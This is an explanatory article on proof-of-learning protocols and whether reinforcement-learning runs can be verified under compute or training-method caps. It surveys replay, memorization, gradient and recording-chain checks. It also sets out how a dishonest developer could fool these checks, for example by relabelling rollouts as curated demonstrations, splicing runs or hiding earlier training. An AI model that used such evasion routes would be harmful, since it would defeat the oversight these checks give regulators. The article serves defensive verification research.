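# Proof-of-Learning for Reinforcement Learning: Can a Training Run That Generates Its Own Data Be Verified?

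## Basic concepts: training records, commitments and reinforcement learning

Proof-of-learning is a way of checking how a developer trained a neural network. The developer keeps a record of the training run, and a second party re-runs parts of it to see whether the recorded computation leads from one saved stage of the model to the next. Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed the method for ordinary training, where the developer has the data before the run starts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training examples during the run, and a score on each example determines whether the model becomes more or less likely to write similar ones. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls reinforcement learning a "load-bearing component" of today's leading language models, so a checking method that covers only fixed data misses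 much of what developers do.

The gap matters once a rule treats reinforcement learning differently from other training. For example, a government might cap the amount of reinforcement learning that a developer may apply to a language model, to keep such models from becoming autonomous agents. The developer would then need a way to prove that it had stayed under the cap. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, lists the fraction of steps trained by reinforcement learning among the properties that an inspector might check. It also sketches a rule under which a model that has had more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning for code generation may not exceed a certain benchmark score.

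Draft agreements have since moved in this direction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI, has published a model treaty that measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. The treaty would ban all training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and would ban post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text, above 10<sup>23</sup> (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). A run of 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would therefore be banned if it were post-training, but could otherwise be allowed with approval and monitoring. Under the treaty's full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would also confirm that permitted runs use only approved methods, for example those on a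 whitelist. Both provisions work only if someone can tell one kind of training from another. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists proof-of-learning among the problems that still need solving.

### Prover, verifier and training transcript

The developer who makes a claim about a training run is the *prover*, and the party who checks the claim is the *verifier*. They might be a company and its regulator, or two states that have signed an agreement. Shavit assumes the prover is a *covert adversary*, a term from cryptography for someone who would gain by breaking the rules but will do so only if they can still appear compliant.

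This assumption makes the verifier's job much easier, because the verifier only needs a high enough chance of detecting cheating to deter a prover who cares about appearing compliant. Shavit's example calculations for chip inspections aim at a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run. Shavit also treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, much as a financial auditor would. The model does not cover a prover who breaks the rule openly, a case that Scher and colleagues leave to sanctions and other enforcement.

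The prover hands over a *training transcript*. In Shavit's definition, it has three parts: the settings needed to reproduce the run (including the random seed and the loss function), the training data in the order the run used it, and a series of intermediate copies of the model.

### Gradient steps and checkpoints

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its weights, which together determine the probability it gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, computes a *loss* that measures how badly the model does on them, and works out the gradient, which is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

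$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_k; \text{batch}_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ stands for the weights after $k$ steps and $\alpha$ for the learning rate. A large run repeats this update thousands or millions of times. Optimizers such as Adam also keep running averages of earlier gradients, so a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights, must include this optimizer state for training to resume from it.

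Given a checkpoint and the batches and settings used after it, training produces the next checkpoint almost deterministically, though results from two machines may differ in the last digits. Proof-of-learning relies on this to verify training by re-running selected stretches between checkpoints.

### Commitments and Merkle trees

Before re-running anything, the verifier needs to know that the prover cannot rewrite the transcript afterwards. The transcript is far too big to send to the verifier in full (one checkpoint may take terabytes), and the prover will usually want to keep it secret. The prover therefore keeps the file and immediately publishes its cryptographic hash. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the file changes the string completely, and nobody knows how to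 find two files with the same string. If the verifier later asks for the file, only the original will match the published hash. A hash published for this purpose is called a *commitment*.

A hash alone keeps a value secret only if outsiders cannot guess the value. If the prover commits to a reward of 0 or 1, anyone can hash both values and see which one matches, so the prover has to mix in a secret random number before hashing.

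A *Merkle tree* commits to many items at once. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training done by someone else, uses one for checkpoints, optimizer states and data. With eight checkpoints, numbered 0 to 7, the prover hashes each one together with its position, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single *root*, and publishes only the root. To show later that checkpoint 5 was included, the prover reveals it along with three other hashes: that of checkpoint 4, the joint hash of 6 and 7, and the joint hash of 0 to 3. The verifier uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the published one. The number of extra hashes grows with the logarithm of the number of items, so a million items require about twenty, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

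*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), an early use of hash trees in this field, has the prover sign the root of a tree over the run's details, so that a verifier can later check only part of the procedure. A recent design, *SciCheck* (2026), has the trainer record a new root at the end of every epoch (one pass through the data). The verifier picks the stretches to re-run only after the root is recorded, using randomness that did not exist when the trainer committed, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. This order is essential because a trainer who knew the selection in advance could compute those stretches honestly and make up the rest.

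A commitment fixes what the prover recorded and by what date, but it does not show that the record is true. A prover can commit to invented data as easily as to real data. This limitation matters a great deal for reinforcement learning, where the training run generates its own data.

Hashes are also sensitive to numerical noise. If a re-run differs from the original in one final digit, its hash will look unrelated. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) logs how the trainer rounded certain numbers, so that an auditor can round them the same way and should arrive at the same root. *SciCheck* instead opens the committed weights and measures their distance from the re-run's weights, relative to how far the weights moved in that stretch of training.

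### One reinforcement-learning step

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over the next token, given the text so far. A training step works as follows.

A reinforcement learning step begins with a prompt, such as Lambert's example asking for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The policy then samples several answers, drawing one token after another from its own probabilities. Each complete answer is a *rollout*. Suppose there are four rollouts. Two give the correct answer, 77. One gives 78 because it wrongly includes 1 as a prime, and one gives 58 because it leaves out 19.

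Next comes the *reward*. For a question with a checkable answer, a short program can compare the final number with 77 and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, which gives rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1 for answers of 77, 78, 58, 77. (Where no such check exists, developers often use a second model to do the scoring.)

The training program then converts rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better each rollout did than expected on that prompt. A popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Here the mean and standard deviation are both 1/2, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. If all four answers had been correct, every reward would have equalled the mean, and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

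Finally, the program updates the weights so as to make the first and fourth rollouts more probable and the other two less so. The formula behind this is the *policy gradient*. The aim is to raise the expected reward, which for a prompt $x$ is the sum over all possible answers $y$ of the answer's probability times its reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

Only the probabilities depend on the weights. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of this sum is again an average over the policy's own answers, namely the expected value of $R \, \nabla \log \pi$. Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expectation unchanged so long as the baseline does not depend on the answer, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the extra term cancels. What remains is the usual form:

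$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

In words, the policy gradient is the expected value of the advantage times the gradient of the log-probability. Nobody can average over all possible answers, so the program averages over the rollouts it has:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_1) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_2) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_3) + \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_4)\big]$$

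### The same step as weighted supervised learning

Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler kind of training in which a model learns to imitate example answers, written by people or by other models. Its loss is the average negative log-probability of those answers. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes out a factor that usually goes unmentioned: every example's gradient carries a weight of 1. With the weights $w_i$ made explicit, the loss is

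$$L(\theta) = -\tfrac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

If the four rollouts go into this formula with their advantages as the weights, a gradient step on $L$ is exactly the reinforcement-learning update above. This correspondence is well known, though authors tend to present it in the other direction, by describing supervised fine-tuning as a form of reinforcement learning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), for instance, describes it as a policy gradient with a fixed dataset and an advantage of 1. In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) cover both kinds of training with a single loss, whose coefficients the program computes at the current model weights and then holds constant while it takes the gradient. They point out that this makes the gradients equal, but not necessarily the objectives. Equal gradients are enough for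 someone replaying a training step, because only the gradient changes the model weights.

The weights depend on the rule the developer chose for computing advantages. Here are the four rollouts under several rules that Lambert describes, with plain supervised learning for comparison.

| Final answer | Reward | GRPO | Mean subtracted, no division | Mean of the other three subtracted | Raw reward | Supervised, all four |
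|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 1 | +1 | +1/2 | +2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 78 | 0 | −1 | −1/2 | −2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 58 | 0 | −1 | −1/2 | −2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 77 | 1 | +1 | +1/2 | +2/3 | 1 | 1 |

A training transcript with many negative weights warrants a check for reinforcement learning, though the weights alone may not prove that it was used. Li and colleagues show that a nonnegative weight on an example can strengthen or weaken the push towards it but never reverse its direction, and the methods they analyse for reweighting supervised examples all use nonnegative weights.

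But the raw-reward column has no minus signs, and it is still a legitimate policy gradient. Lambert includes the total reward among the quantities that may multiply the log-probability, and leaving out the baseline makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. The two wrong answers get weight 0, which leaves a supervised step on two correct solutions, each with weight 1. (The average divides by four instead of two, but changing the learning rate can make up for that.) In a transcript, this step would look like fine-tuning on a small set of good worked answers. It differs in where the answers came from and what decided their weights, so a rule that recognised reinforcement learning by the form of the update would be easy to get around.

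### On-policy and off-policy samples

The subscript $y \sim \pi_\theta$ in the policy gradient formula means that the samples must come from the model with its current weights at each training step. Training is *on-policy* if it meets this requirement and *off-policy* if it uses samples from older weights or from another model. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) also classifies supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of expert demonstrations as off-policy.

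Real runs are often only partly on-policy. Lambert reports that developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch of rollouts, and after the first step the weights are no longer the ones that produced the batch. In systems that generate and train at the same time, the copy of the model that generates rollouts can also have different weights from the copy being trained. The standard correction multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that sampled it. If the older policy gave a token probability 0.20 and the current one gives it 0.22, the ratio is 1.1, and an advantage of −1 becomes a coefficient of −1.1. Common algorithms set the coefficient to zero when the ratio has already moved too far in the desired direction. In strictly on-policy training the ratio is always 1. In both cases,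 each token contributes a number times the gradient of its log-probability, so the update is still equivalent to supervised learning with a weight on each token.

Suppose a verifier replays the prime-number step. The verifier re-runs the update from the starting checkpoint, using the text of the four answers, their weights and the optimizer settings, and gets the recorded next checkpoint. This is good evidence that the update took place as described. But the update uses the answers only as text, so the result would be exactly the same if a different model or a person had written them, or if the prover had sampled four hundred answers and kept the four it liked best. The verifier can also recompute the rewards by comparing each answer with 77, but this confirms only the scores, not who or what wrote the answers.

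Under a cap on reinforcement learning, the prover has an incentive to label rollouts as "curated demonstrations" in the transcript, and every replay will still succeed.

### Certifying a declared run and excluding an undeclared one

The developer's original problem of proving compliance with a limit involves two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a run the prover has declared really turned the starting model into the final one through the recorded samples, rewards and updates. The prover wants to show that it did and can offer a transcript as evidence. As just described, replaying the transcript confirms the updates but doesn't explain where the samples came from. A better transcript with further checks might reduce this difficulty.

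The other question is whether the prover did any reinforcement learning that it has not declared. This could be a hidden stretch in the history of the same model or a separate model unknown to the verifier. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) partly addresses the first case. It describes a system that records every update of a run in a signed chain, replays occasional updates, and lets a verifier check whether a given piece of data was used or left out. These checks cover only the run in the chain. Shavit states that companies could publish hashed transcripts of their large runs without showing that they had trained nothing else. His proposal therefore also has inspectors sample the chips themselves, to account for computation that no transcript mentions. A developer who only wants others to believe its published training recipe needs only certification, but enforcing a cap on reinforcement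 learning requires answering both questions.

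## How proof-of-learning checks a training run

Jia and colleagues designed *Proof-of-Learning* for ownership disputes and outsourced training. In an ownership dispute, a thief might steal a company's model weights and claim to have trained the model. Unlike the company, the thief has no record of the training and has to invent one, which the protocol aims to make at least as much work as honest training. In outsourced training, a customer pays for computation on machines it doesn't control and wants to know that the work took place. In both cases the prover has to show effort, and it doesn't matter if some other record could have led to the same weights. A regulator needs more than that, so later researchers had to change several parts of the protocol.

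### What the prover logs

At every training step, the prover logs which data points were in the batch, a hash of that data, and the settings, such as the learning rate. Every $k$ steps, it also saves the weights. When the run ends, the prover encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it. It then signs the record and publishes the signature with a timestamp, so that nobody can copy the record and claim to have had it first.

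If the dataset is private, the prover can withhold it and release only the batches the verifier asks for, which the verifier checks against the logged hashes. This gives little privacy when training repeats the data many times. Jia and colleagues trained image classifiers for 200 epochs. If a verifier re-runs a tenth of each epoch, a given image has a 90% chance of staying unseen in one epoch, but less than a one-in-a-billion chance of staying unseen in all 200. Reinforcement learning normally uses each rollout for only a few gradient steps and then discards it, so a verifier who re-ran a tenth of such a run would never see most of the rollouts.

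### The starting weights

Training from scratch starts with weights drawn at random from a known distribution. The prover names the distribution, and the verifier applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each layer of the first checkpoint. For every value $x$, this test compares the share of the layer's weights below $x$ with the share expected under the distribution, and takes the largest gap. The verifier rejects the record if the gap in any layer is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

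Without this test, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the random starting weights happened to be very good. At a significance level of 1%, a small image classifier (ResNet-20) failed the test after about seven updates, and a larger one (ResNet-50) failed after a single update. At that point both models were barely better than random guessing.

Reinforcement learning of a language model usually starts from a model that has already been trained extensively, so its first checkpoint would fail the check for random initialization. Jia and colleagues propose a *chain of trust*, in which the prover also supplies a proof-of-learning for the starting weights, and for whatever those started from, back to a random initialization. The chances of acceptance multiply along the chain, so if each honest record passes with probability 99%, a chain of five passes with probability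 of about 95%. If reinforcement learning is capped, the verifier must check the earlier links too, because the prover may have done the forbidden training before the declared run began.

### Choosing segments and re-running them

The verifier next computes the distance between each checkpoint and the one before it. Within each epoch it ranks these distances and selects the $Q$ largest. For each selected segment, the verifier

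1. loads the checkpoint $W_t$ at the start of the segment,
2. fetches the logged batches and checks their hashes,
3. applies the $k$ updates to get its own weights $W'_{t+k}$, and
4. accepts the segment if the distance between $W'_{t+k}$ and the prover's $W_{t+k}$ is at most a threshold $\delta$.

A verifier that checks $Q$ segments of $k$ steps in each epoch of $S$ steps re-runs a fraction $Qk/S$ of the training. In the image experiments $S$ was 390, so checking one 39-step segment per epoch would mean re-running a tenth of the training.

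The verifier checks the largest updates because genuine gradient steps are small, while a forgery made with little compute tends to contain a large jump somewhere. Jia and colleagues tested this on a record that spliced together a new run from random weights and an epoch of further training on the "stolen" model. Every update was genuine except the jump from the first run's weights to the second's. Checking one random step in each epoch would have found the jump with probability 1/390. But the jump was far larger than any genuine update, so checking the largest update in each epoch finds it immediately.

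A prover who knows $Q$ can exploit this rule by making $Q$ legitimate but oversized updates in every epoch, which use up the verifier's checks. One suggested remedy is to also check some randomly chosen segments.

### Setting the distance threshold

Even an honest re-run won't match the record exactly, because chips add long lists of numbers in varying orders and the resulting small errors carry over from each training step to the next. Jia and colleagues model this as independent random noise at each step and show that the entropy of the process then grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of paths the weights might take grows exponentially. The verifier therefore compares short segments instead of whole runs.

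Two measurements bracket the threshold. The lower one is the *reproduction error* $\varepsilon_{\text{repr}}$, the distance between an honest prover's checkpoint and the verifier's re-run of the same segment. The upper one is a reference distance $d_{\text{ref}}$ between the final weights of two independent runs, which have the same architecture and dataset but different random starting weights and batch order. The threshold has to lie between them:

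$$\max_t \varepsilon_{\text{repr}}(t) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

For ResNet-20, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, the error from re-running a single step was about 0.001 of the reference distance. Re-running all 78,000 steps from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order, gave an error of 0.955. So a verifier who repeated the entire run and compared only the final weights would find an honest prover's model almost as far away as an unrelated model. Forcing the software to use deterministic operations reduced the error to 0.569, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. Saving one checkpoint per epoch, as many developers do anyway, worked better and left the training unchanged.

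The allowed range for $\delta$ is wide, and this is a weakness. A short segment may move the weights by much less than $d_{\text{ref}}$, so with a generous threshold the verifier could accept a segment in which no training took place at all. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a version of the test that divides the error by the distance travelled:

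$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)} < \epsilon$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the prover's checkpoints at the start and end of segment $i$, and $\hat W_i$ is the result of the re-run. If the prover skipped the training and submitted the same weights twice, $W_i = W_{i-1}$ and the ratio is exactly 2, however short the segment. Scaling the error this way is particularly useful for post-training, which usually changes the weights much less than the original training did.

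### From proof of effort to proof of training data

*Proof-of-Learning* protects only against forgers who use less computation than the original run took. It treats anyone who uses as much or more as having done the work. This is reasonable in an ownership dispute, but a developer who wants to hide a banned training run may be willing to do a second run's worth of computation to produce a clean record.

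Shavit therefore defined a harder problem, *proof-of-training-transcript*, in which the prover has to show that the declared data and settings produced the weights. He didn't solve it. Choi and colleagues then dropped the requirement to verify the settings. In their version, *proof-of-training-data*, the prover must show which dataset produced the final weights, and the verifier must be able to catch any forger whose computation is feasible, even if it exceeds that of the original run. The verifier should, with high probability, accept an honest prover and reject one who declares a dataset $D$ different from the true one, $D^*$. Any protocol that achieved this would also serve as a proof-of-learning. Choi and colleagues don't claim to have one, but they offer heuristic tests as a starting point.

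They divide the task into two conditions:

- **Uniqueness.** The prover can't find a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same final weights through a valid series of checkpoints, even with a lot of time to search.
- **Faithfulness.** If the prover submits checkpoints that training on the declared data could not have produced, the verifier can detect it.

A prover can violate uniqueness by training in secret, declaring the finished model to be the "random" starting point and then adding a short, harmless run. Re-running segments tests faithfulness, and it will never expose this violation because every step in the record is real. To enforce uniqueness, Choi and colleagues make the prover derive the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the whole dataset. They note that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance and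 so can't be hashed before training.

The definition is also too narrow for a rule about reinforcement learning. If the prover falsely labels rollouts as curated demonstrations, the declared text is still exactly the text used in the run, so $D = D^*$ and even a perfect proof-of-training-data would accept the record.

### The memorization test

Re-running is too expensive to apply to every segment, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test of whether a checkpoint really came from training on the data that the prover lists for it. They found one in a side effect of training. For a while after a language model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage slightly better than comparable text it has never seen. They measure this for a passage $d$ and a checkpoint $W$ as

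$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\big[\mathcal{L}(d', W)\big] - \mathcal{L}(d, W)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $D_v$ is a set of validation passages that the prover keeps out of training. An easy passage will have a positive score even if the model never trained on it, so the tests mostly use the change in the score across one segment:

$$\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}(d, i) = \mathcal{M}(d, W_i) - \mathcal{M}(d, W_{i-1})$$

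Suppose the average loss on the validation passages falls from 3.25 at checkpoint 4 to 3.20 at checkpoint 5, while the loss on a passage listed for the fifth segment falls from 3.24 to 3.10. The passage's memorization score rises from 0.01 to 0.10, so $\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}$ is 0.09. The model improved on the validation passages during the segment, but it improved more on this passage.

A single passage gives little evidence because the scores are noisy, so the verifier samples many passages from a segment and counts how many have a $\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}$ above the training-set median. If the segment's data had no connection with the checkpoint, about half would score above the median. In a sample of 100 passages, 65 or more would do so by chance only about once in 600 tries. Pooling the counts over all checkpoints gives strong evidence about whether the run followed the declared data order.

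A variant estimates an upper limit on how much of the declared data the prover skipped. The verifier finds the value of $\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}$ below which, for example, 10% of the validation passages fall. Passages that the model trained on should rarely score that low, but skipped ones should do so about as often as validation passages. If 5% of a segment's passages fall below that value, at most about half of the segment can have been skipped, because skipping more would have put more than 5% below it. Since this is only an upper limit, Choi and colleagues treat a high result as a reason to re-run the segment, not as proof of cheating.

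It isn't obvious how to apply the test to reinforcement learning. Rollouts with a negative advantage, such as the two wrong answers in the prime-number example, should have a higher loss after the step, so under the current test they would look like data the model had never trained on. A verifier could perhaps check whether the loss fell on rollouts with a positive advantage and rose on those with a negative one. But the policy wrote these texts itself and already gave them fairly high probability, so held-out text from another source would be a poor comparison. Choi and colleagues tested only ordinary language-model training.

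### What the tests caught on GPT-2 and Pythia

The main experiments used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Choi and colleagues trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text for 18,000 steps, just under one pass through the data, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers released the exact order of the training data.

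On average, memorization of each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then faded. The pattern disappeared when the experimenters compared the checkpoints with a randomly reordered version of the data. Sampling 1% of the data was enough to detect the pattern, and in some cases 0.1% was enough. The pattern was stronger in larger models and weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low. By then it was hard to distinguish from noise in the smallest Pythia model, but it remained clear to the end in the 1-billion-parameter model.

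The experimenters then played the part of a dishonest prover:

- They spliced two GPT-2 runs together after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at that point, and the model's memory of all earlier segments cut off abruptly.
- They replaced part of a run with weighted averages of an early and a late checkpoint. By spacing these well they could make the loss on validation text look entirely normal, but the false checkpoints showed no memory of the data listed for them.
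- They skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data. With 1% sampling, the upper limit separated even the smallest of these cases from honest training on GPT-2. It gave no useful limit for the smallest Pythia model.
- They added undeclared data to one segment, either half as much again from the same source or 5% of computer code. The memorization test found nothing, because a verifier can't measure the loss on text that it doesn't have. The segment did show an unusually large change in the weights, and re-running it revealed the addition.

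Undeclared reinforcement learning inside a declared run adds training data, which the low-compute test can't detect. To catch it, the verifier has to re-run a segment that contains the added data. If the prover spread the additions across much of the run, a few randomly chosen segments would probably include some of them. Choi and colleagues concede that their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a small number of segments.

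The tests add 1.3% to the compute used for training. For each segment, the verifier computes four sets of losses, each on 1% as many passages as the segment contains, and computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as a training step: $4 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac13 \approx 0.013$. This figure excludes re-running segments. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so re-running one would add 5.6%, over four times as much as all the statistical tests together. The verifier also needs hardware capable of repeating the training.

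### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Systems from 2026 mostly try to reduce the compute needed for re-running and make the check harder to fool. *OVIG* is for customers who pay an outside company to fine-tune a model. It still re-runs segments of training, but it compares gradients instead of measuring the distance between weights.

After re-running a segment, the auditor has two sets of weights for the segment's endpoint, one from its own run and one from the provider. It computes the gradient of the loss at each set of weights, using the same batch for both. It then subtracts one gradient from the other, coordinate by coordinate, and summarizes the absolute differences in a profile of 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. The auditor computes a second profile in the same way, but with each difference measured relative to the size of the gradient at that coordinate. It accepts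 the segment only if every percentile in both profiles is below a limit.

A calibration stage before the job starts sets the limits. Someone trains honestly for a short time and replays the result on different kinds of accelerator (ten in the main tests). The largest differences found in these honest replays determine the profile, which the designers tripled in the attack tests as a safety margin.

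The designers use gradients to account for the curvature of the loss. For a small difference $\delta W$ between two sets of weights, the gradients differ by approximately $H\,\delta W$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A plain distance treats all directions in weight space alike, whereas multiplying by $H$ enlarges a difference in directions where the loss curves sharply and shrinks it where the loss is nearly flat. The percentiles help reveal large deviations in a few coordinates, which a single overall distance can hide.

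To test this, the designers let a dishonest provider add a second gradient to each update to push the model towards a chosen wrong answer. The provider used the largest push that the check would accept. The table below shows how often the push changed the model's answer for different numbers of steps between checkpoints.

| Model | Check | 1 step | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (language model) | Distance between weights | 0% | 13% | 100% |
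| Qwen3-4B | Gradient percentiles | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet (image classifier) | Distance between weights | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet | Gradient percentiles | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When a simplified version of the memorization test was the only check, the attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded 86% of the time, the same as with no check at all. This is unsurprising, since the provider did train on all the declared data. The gradient check rarely rejected honest providers. Its highest rejection rate for them was 1.1%, when the designers calibrated the limits on mathematics problems and applied them to general instructions.

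Long segments keep the scheme's storage needs manageable. For a modelled run of a million steps on one 24.9-million-parameter part of Qwen3-4B, storing evidence at every step would take about 91 TiB, while storing it every 2,000 steps takes 46 GiB. With five auditors, verification adds 3.1% to the run's computation if 1% of the segments are checked, 14.3% if 5% are checked, and 28.4% if 10% are checked. These figures exclude the one-off calibration.

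The method depends on fixed data. Before the job begins, the customer publishes commitments to the dataset, the random seeds and the rules for forming batches, so both sides can work out every batch in advance. This is impossible in reinforcement learning, because the contents of later batches depend on weights that don't exist yet. The tests covered supervised fine-tuning, image and text classification and an image generator, but not reinforcement learning. The limits on gradient differences would also need to be checked again. They work partly because differences between honestly computed gradients are largest early in training and then shrink, so a short calibration at the start covers the rest. It is an open question whether these differences also shrink in reinforcement learning.

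### Recording every update

Liu and Sharma move the re-running from the verifier's machine to the trainer's. In Training Witnesses, a recording program runs alongside the training program and creates a signed record for each update:

1. Before the update, it records a short *sketch* of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and a hash of the batch.
2. After the update, it records the new sketch and the new optimizer hash.
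3. It hashes these entries together with the previous record, and uses the result to decide whether to replay this update. In the experiments it replayed 1% of them.
4. For a replay, it restores the earlier state, runs the declared update program again and compares the results. It checks the sketch, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.

Each record has to begin with the state in which the previous one ended. The verifier checks the chain's signatures and links and confirms that the program chose the replays correctly. It doesn't need hardware that could train the model.

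The sketch lets the program track the weights at every step without saving them all. The program multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed, narrow matrix $Q$ and hashes the product $\theta Q$. Many different weight matrices share the same product, so a cheater could in principle alter the weights without altering the sketch. But Liu and Sharma prove that if $Q$ has $l$ columns, any such alteration must change at least $l+1$ entries in each row it touches, or eleven entries if $Q$ has ten columns.

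The chance of catching a cheat depends on the type of cheating. Swapping a batch changes the gradient, and with it the running averages in an optimizer such as Adam, so a replay of that step will expose the swap. If 1% of updates are replayed, a trainer who alters 100 updates escapes with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, and one who alters 300 escapes with probability 5%. A change to the weights alone that leaves the sketch intact is harder to catch, because only the single random weight can reveal it. If the change affects 1,000 weights out of 100 million, a replay has a one-in-100,000 chance of hitting one. For this case Liu and Sharma rely on experiments, in which they optimized the weights of a 100-million-parameter model to change its behaviour on chosen texts while trying to keep the sketch the same. The sketch still changed detectably in every result they plot.

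The overhead tests used GPT-style models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a 2-billion-parameter model split across two GPUs, training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. The overhead is higher on a single GPU, where the program can't do its copying while chips communicate with each other.

The weak point is the recording program, because it runs on the machine of the party it is supposed to check. The practical version protects the program's signing keys with obfuscated code, which Liu and Sharma explicitly assume the trainer can't forge or modify. They call the protection of the surrounding Python environment "best-effort". That may be enough for a public leaderboard of research models, which is one of their aims, but a government that suspected another of hiding a training run would be unlikely to rely on it. They also describe a version that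 replaces the obfuscated code with cryptographic proofs, which takes more computation.

Training Witnesses fits reinforcement learning better than the earlier systems do, because it commits to each batch as it arrives and doesn't need the whole dataset in advance. It also accepts any self-contained update program, which could include a policy-gradient step. However, the main experiments are all on pretraining, and a batch of rollouts would enter the chain as outside text, with no evidence of which model sampled it. Rewards would also enter without evidence of their origin. The public leaderboard can record an evaluation's inputs and outputs, but it doesn't verify how the trainer scored them.

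### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the prover convince a verifier that a computation on secret data was correct, without revealing the data or having anyone repeat the computation. For a training step, the prover would publish commitments to the old weights, the batch and the new weights. It would then prove that it knows values matching all three commitments, and that applying the declared update rule to the old weights and the batch gives the new weights. If each proof starts from the commitment to the new weights from the previous proof, the proofs cover the whole run, and the verifier no longer has to sample segments or allow a tolerance in the weights.

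The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proofs. Liu and Sharma cite an earlier system that needs a little less than a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with a trillion parameters would need about a day per update, and a run has many thousands of updates.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in a 2026 blueprint that such proofs are nonetheless possible for frontier training. Liu and Sharma describe the blueprint as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware. Both the blueprint and its extension to reinforcement learning are designs with estimated costs. Proving only the update step, like re-running it, would not show where the batch came from. The prover would also have to prove that the committed weights generated the text, which means proving the sampling of every token.

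## Committing the training data before the run begins

Re-running an update, or proving it correct, doesn't show who wrote the batch. If all the data exists before the run, the prover can commit to the whole dataset before the model has any weights. This takes little work and shows that the model didn't write the data, though not who did.

### A random seed computed from the data

Choi and colleagues fix the dataset through the random seed, which a developer can normally pick at will. Under this protocol, the prover hashes each of the $a$ examples in the dataset $D$, joins the hashes end to end, appends a number $s_{rand}$ and hashes the result:

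$$h_i = H(d_i), \qquad s = H\big(h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, h_a \,\|\, s_{rand}\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $d_i$ is the $i$-th example and $\|$ joins two strings.

Two public generators turn the seed into the initial weights, $W_0 = G_r(s)$, and the data order, $S = G_p(s)$. The examples at the end of that order become the validation set, so the prover can't hand-pick those either. The prover freely chooses $s_{rand}$, a 32-bit number, so it can repeat an experiment on the same data from a different start.

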